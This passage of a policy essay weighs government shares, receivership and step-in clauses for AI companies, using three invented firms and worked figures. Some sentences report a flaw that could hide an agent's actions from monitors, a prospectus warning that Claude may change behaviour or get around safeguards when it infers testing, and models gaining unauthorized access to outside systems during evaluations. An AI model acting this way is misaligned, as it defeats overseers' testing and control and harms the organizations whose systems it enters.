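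The pause lasted eleven days, or 3% of a year, so it delayed OpenAI little, and it led to useful repairs. It is unknown whether OpenAI would accept a pause long enough for a competitor to overtake it. Outsiders also had only a limited view of the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that an earlier review had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). To check the repairs, a government would have needed a right to inspect, which it can get by law as well as through shares.

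On 12 September, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Two days later President Trump refused to help, replying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Congress is divided, and she thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident.

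Trump repeated his refusal in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed any form of "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because opposition to "globalist" rules would leave room for strict American ones. Both report that he promised not to allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

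The common-ownership model assumes that a shared owner wants to maximize total profit and so prefers its companies to compete less with each other. A president who wants to beat China could instead use the government's votes to demand more training runs and earlier releases. Half-ownership under this administration might therefore speed up the race, whatever the value of λ.

The administration is more willing to slow foreign developers. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licenses from data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to limit the use of American-designed chips abroad by China and other adversaries.

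A larger lead over China could give American developers time for more precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. But the closest competitor of OpenAI or Anthropic is usually another American company, which can still buy the same chips.

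## Choosing between a stake and receivership: three worked cases

Officials who are deciding what to do about a particular AI company can work through four questions in order.

1. **What is the harm?** They should be able to say in one sentence who would lose what. "AI is too powerful" is too vague, because nobody can check a measure against it.
2. **Would an ordinary rule or tax prevent it?** Officials should consider these first, because they also cover the company's competitors.
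3. **How fast must the state act?** Even the Intel deal, which the government rushed, took eleven days from the first meeting with the chief executive. A new law usually takes months. A receiver could start within a day, but only if a statute already allows it.
4. **Of the measures that are fast enough, which is best?** Officials should compare how easily they could undo each one, what it would cost, and what they would need to know. A tax collector needs the company's accounts, the holder of a veto must understand test results, and a receiver has to run the company.

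The answers differ for the three invented companies below.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Profitable and safe | Solvent, but ignores safety orders | Nearly out of cash |
| Annual revenue | $60 billion | $50 billion | $12 billion |
| Annual costs | $40 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| Value of all its shares | $400 billion | $300 billion | $20 billion |

### Alder: the public wants part of the gains

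The complaint about Alder is that a few owners collect nearly all the profit from a technology that may put other people out of work. Alder has broken no rule, so safety regulation has nothing to correct, but the government could share the profit through a tax.

Alder earns $20 billion a year before tax and $15.8 billion after tax at 21%. A 5% stake would entitle the public to $790 million of the after-tax profit each year. The government could collect the same amount by taxing Alder's profit at about 25% instead of 21%.

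Alder pays no dividend, so the stake would bring in no cash until the government sold it. The government could sell it immediately for $20 billion, about 25 times the public's share of current annual profits. After a sale, tax revenue will still grow if profits grow as the buyers expect, and if they don't, the government will have sold the stake for more than it turned out to be worth.

Vetoes would add nothing, because Alder's releases aren't the problem. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes two separate proposals, non-voting public shares to distribute profits and golden shares to address threats to public safety. A government that combined them at Alder would take on safety decisions to solve a revenue problem.

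Receivership would be worse because a receiver preserves a company for its owners and creditors. The public would get none of the profit, and staff and customers might leave. A tax is the better choice, since nothing gets worse if Congress takes a year to pass it. If Alder's owners offer free shares anyway, the government should accept them without voting rights and sell them gradually.

### Birch: the company ignores lawful orders

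Birch earns $30 billion in revenue from a model that, according to government tests, helps strangers break into hospital networks, and an attack could come any day. The testing agency has issued three lawful orders to restrict the model, but Birch has ignored them all and paid the fines.

**Regulation alone** may have failed only because the fine is too small. After running costs of $18 billion a year, the model leaves Birch with $12 billion, or about $33 million a day. If the fine is $20 million a day, the higher of the two figures journalists have reported for the AI Kill Switch Act, Birch gains $13 million a day by disobeying. A fine of $50 million a day would make disobedience unprofitable, and officials should try it if the law already allows it. But managers who expect to overtake a rival might accept a loss of $17 million a day for months, while hospitals remained exposed.

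**A 5% stake with vetoes** would come too late, because Birch would have to agree to it. Even if the government already held one on the terms drafted earlier, managers who ignore orders backed by fines might ignore a veto too. The agreed penalty of 5% of annual revenue would be $2.5 billion, which Birch earns from the model in about 11 weeks. The government's right to see test results would be more useful, because officials might have learned of the danger before the release.

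Receivership suits Birch best. A receiver can restrict the model on the first day, and the state doesn't need to know how to train a better one. The state does have to prove that the orders were lawful and that Birch disobeyed them, and then retain the engineers who can carry out the orders.

This would still be expensive. Suppose staff and customers leave and Birch loses 20% of its value, or $60 billion. If a successful attack would cost $1 trillion, the receivership is worth that loss only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 6 percentage points. Officials who want control of Birch could easily exaggerate how much damage an attack would do and how likely it is, so the judge should demand evidence for both.

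Researchers' departures may matter less in future, as AI automates more research. The former laboratory worker jhallard argues that a laboratory run by 15 executives with automated research would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already writes more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. But a receiver who replaced engineers with AI agents would rely on the kind of system the orders were meant to restrain.

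### Cedar: hospitals and banks depend on a company with no money

Cedar loses $18 billion a year, or about $49 million a day, and has $1.5 billion left, enough for 30 days. It spends $14 billion on training new models, $12 billion on running existing ones for customers, and $4 billion on staff and everything else. Hospitals and banks account for only $1.2 billion of its revenue, but some of them can't work safely without its models.

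The government could have prevented most of this harm with an earlier rule requiring Cedar to hold a reserve. Suppose serving just the hospitals and banks costs $2.2 billion a year, including a small staff. A reserve of about $540 million would then pay for 90 days of service, during which those customers could move to another supplier. Ordering Cedar to keep its service going achieves nothing if the order comes on the day Cedar runs out of money.

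A 5% stake wouldn't rescue Cedar either. At a valuation of $20 billion, the government would pay about $1.05 billion for the new shares, enough to cover Cedar's losses for another 21 days, and any veto rights it gained would bring in no more cash. Covering a full year's losses would take $18 billion, which would give the government 47% of the enlarged company. jhallard warns of a "bailout trap", in which the state guarantees a laboratory's computing bills, demands board seats and reports in return, and thereby slows it down.

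A receiver could stop training and reduce the shortfall to $4 billion a year, or $2 billion over six months, but only if it could get out of Cedar's computing contracts. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that about 80% of Anthropic's computing commitments are non-cancellable. If Cedar could cancel only 20% of its training costs, the six-month shortfall would be $7.6 billion. American bankruptcy law lets a company abandon burdensome contracts and leaves the supplier with a claim for damages, and a receivership statute should do the same. The suppliers would then bear the loss, which could put one of them in financial trouble too if it were large enough.

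If the receiver kept only the hospitals and banks as customers, six months would cost about $500 million. This is the best option for Cedar unless a buyer appears quickly. The main danger is that customers will use the six months to put off moving, so the receiver should set each one a deadline.

### A small stake with step-in rights

A government that wants some protection before a legislature passes a receivership statute could negotiate a minority stake with step-in rights. The state would be a shareholder with no part in running the company until an agreed event occurred. It could then decide, for example, who can use a model, while the board kept running everything else.

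Infrastructure companies and their financiers already use step-in rights. Banks that lend to public-private projects can typically appoint a new operator after a default or, in extreme cases, take temporary control of the project company (InsiderPH, *The 'silent partners'*, 2026). Public authorities often have step-in rights of their own, and the World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) covers the two kinds in separate chapters.

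Two model contracts show how lawyers write the authority's version. The UK government's *Core Terms* (2025) are for public service contracts worth more than £20 million or unusually complex ones, according to the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract Terms*. The *Sample Public-Private Partnership Agreement* from GPSC, a World Bank programme for cities, is for facilities that a company builds and runs for a public authority.

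| | UK government | GPSC |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Events listed in a schedule | A serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment; a statutory duty; or a stoppage longer than an agreed number of hours |
| Notice | Written, with the trigger, the services affected, the start date and the expected length | At least 24 hours |
| Time to repair | 10 working days to propose a plan after certain failures; in more serious cases, an outside adviser for up to 60 working days | None required before step-in; a breach becomes a default after 5 days, and the authority can end the contract if the default lasts more than 30 days after notice |
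| Who pays | The supplier bears its own costs, and the authority deducts what it spends from the supplier's fees; the authority covers extra expenses for certain triggers, including some that are not the supplier's fault | The authority, if it acts on a statutory duty or a safety risk that the company's breach did not cause; otherwise the company |
| Handing back | The supplier submits a plan at least 20 working days before it resumes | The authority gives 21 days' notice |

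The gentler steps in the British contract are worth copying. A supplier has to propose a repair plan even if it denies responsibility. If the authority demands an outside adviser, the supplier must pay for one the authority has approved. It must also follow the adviser's reasonable recommendations once the authority agrees to them. An AI company with poor security could get this help before anyone took control of it.

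The British contract bars the authority from stepping in over a failure the authority caused, or over one caused by an event outside the supplier's control while that event lasts. A clause in Law Insider's *Authority Step-In Sample Clauses* allows step-in during an emergency even if the contractor is not in default. The emergency clause is better for AI, because the state shouldn't have to prove the company at fault while a foreign spy is copying its model weights. However, the state should pay if it steps in when the company is not in default.

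A clause for an AI company might combine these ideas as follows.

| Event | Notice and time to repair | What the state takes over | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disobeys a lawful order to restrict a model | None after the order's own deadline | Control of who can use that model | The company |
| It hides or falsifies a test result | 10 working days to correct the record, then an adviser for 60 | Safety testing, if the adviser finds no progress | The company |
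| It has less than 30 days' cash | 5 days to prove that new money is coming | Service to hospitals, banks and other listed customers | The state, which the company later repays |
| An outsider is stealing the weights | None | Custody of the weights | The state, unless the company's breach let the thief in |

A step-in clause would bind only those who signed it. GPSC's sample clause requires the company to transfer its rights under contracts and permits to the authority during the step-in, if the authority reasonably asks, so an AI company should get its cloud suppliers to agree to such a transfer in advance. The clause also couldn't stop Cedar's creditors from seizing its cash, because only a court can do that. Step-in rights would work better at Birch than at Cedar, if Birch had accepted them before it began ignoring orders.

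The state doesn't strictly need shares for any of this. But if it buys shares, it can ask for step-in rights in return and have them written into the company's charter, where they bind later owners. The testing agency should decide when to step in, rather than the fund that holds the shares.

### Whether a trigger for dangerous capabilities can be objective

It is fairly easy to prove that a company is short of cash or has disobeyed an order, but much harder to define a dangerous capability. Computing power is simple to measure, and ARI, the advocacy group behind the proposed 72-hour emergency orders, would use it to decide which developers its rules cover. The rules would apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But computing power would be a poor reason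 to take over a company. ARI itself calls it an imperfect proxy for capability, because better methods let newer models do as much with less.

Test scores come closer to measuring danger. Suppose the threshold is the one suggested for the draft term sheet, breaking into a defended test network in more than 10% of attempts. If the agency makes 100 independent attempts, a model with a true success rate of 8% has about an 18% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. A model with a true success rate of 12% will fail to cross it about a third of the time. With 1,000 attempts, these error rates fall to about 1% and 3%.

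More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently during tests, because a score can be reproducible and still understate the danger. The Korea Times reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude might change its behaviour or try to get around safeguards if it infers that someone is evaluating it.

Incidents leave better evidence, because logs can prove that a model gained unauthorized access to a system. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models gained such access to other organizations' systems during outside cybersecurity evaluations. If unauthorized access alone were the trigger, the state could have taken over functions at Anthropic four times for incidents the company itself reported. In its plan for reports on automated AI research, ARI says that no developer should be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and a step-in clause needs the same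 protection.

The best solution is to stop a test result from triggering a takeover directly. A company whose model scored above the threshold would have to restrict the model, admit inspectors and repeat the test by a fixed deadline. The state could take over only if the company missed the deadline. Experts would still have to use judgment to set the threshold, but they could do so in public and before anyone knew which company would cross it.

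An audit could start the same countdown. The Korea Times article suggests audits of AI safety controls modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that law, managers must assess their company's financial controls, and at many public companies an independent auditor must also check them. An auditor's opinion isn't fully objective either, but the auditor is not the official who would gain control of the company.

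### The case for having neither

Opponents of both measures can point to how the US government uses the powers it already has. ARI, which favours strict regulation, says that the administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticises the lack of thresholds for deciding when a company has broken its safety commitments, and says it is unclear which agency would decide. According to Cato, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". An administration could use such powers against a company whose models it considered "too woke". Shares and receivership would give the same officials two more ways to threaten companies, and shares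 would also create a conflict of interest, because the government would own part of a company it regulates.

General rules could do much of what a stake or receivership is meant to do. Alder would pay a tax. Under ARI's plan, Birch would have to state in advance when it would stop development or deployment, and would have to halt while anyone disputed whether a precaution was adequate. A permanent team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would check Birch's practices. Cedar would keep a reserve and enter ordinary bankruptcy. Large American airlines have kept flying for years while in bankruptcy.

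This argument is persuasive against the stake, which is not the best choice for any of the three companies, but it is weaker against receivership. Birch's managers have already shown that they won't follow rules, and nobody has to lend a bankrupt Cedar the money to keep hospitals running. Even without a receivership statute, a judge might eventually appoint a receiver at Birch to enforce a court order, and nobody would have planned for it.

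### The case for passing a receivership law early

The Common Dreams article argues that insurance and compensation funds work only for harms that someone can pay for afterwards. For a catastrophe, the government needs licensing, testing and the power to halt an activity beforehand. The article doesn't propose receivership, but its argument supports having receivership available, because an order to halt does little if the managers refuse and nobody can replace them.

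An early law would probably also be fairer. Before a crisis, legislators don't know which company will enter receivership or which party will control the agency, so both parties have a reason to insist on court review and a fixed end date. In an emergency, legislators may accept whatever ministers propose. The British Parliament passed an emergency steel law with no expiry date in a single day in April 2025.

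Cato's complaint about unchecked discretion can support such a law, even though Cato is sceptical of government power over AI. Without a statute, officials facing a company like Birch would use whatever powers they had, as they did with export controls in June. A good statute would let them act only on listed triggers, require them to prove their case to a judge and forbid them to take control of an AI company's management in any other way.

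The law could still do harm if officials used it as a threat, or if lenders lent cheaply to risky developers because they expected a receiver to keep paying the bills. To discourage such lending, shareholders and unsecured lenders should bear losses before the public does in an insolvency, and the state should guarantee service only to listed customers. Threats are harder to prevent, but requiring officials to publish every contact with the company would make threats riskier for them.

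Congress would also need to keep the law up to date. ARI's whole system would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That is too long for a receivership power in this industry, given that ChatGPT was only four years old in November 2026. If the power lapsed after three years instead, Congress would have to review the triggers and the list of protected customers before renewing it.
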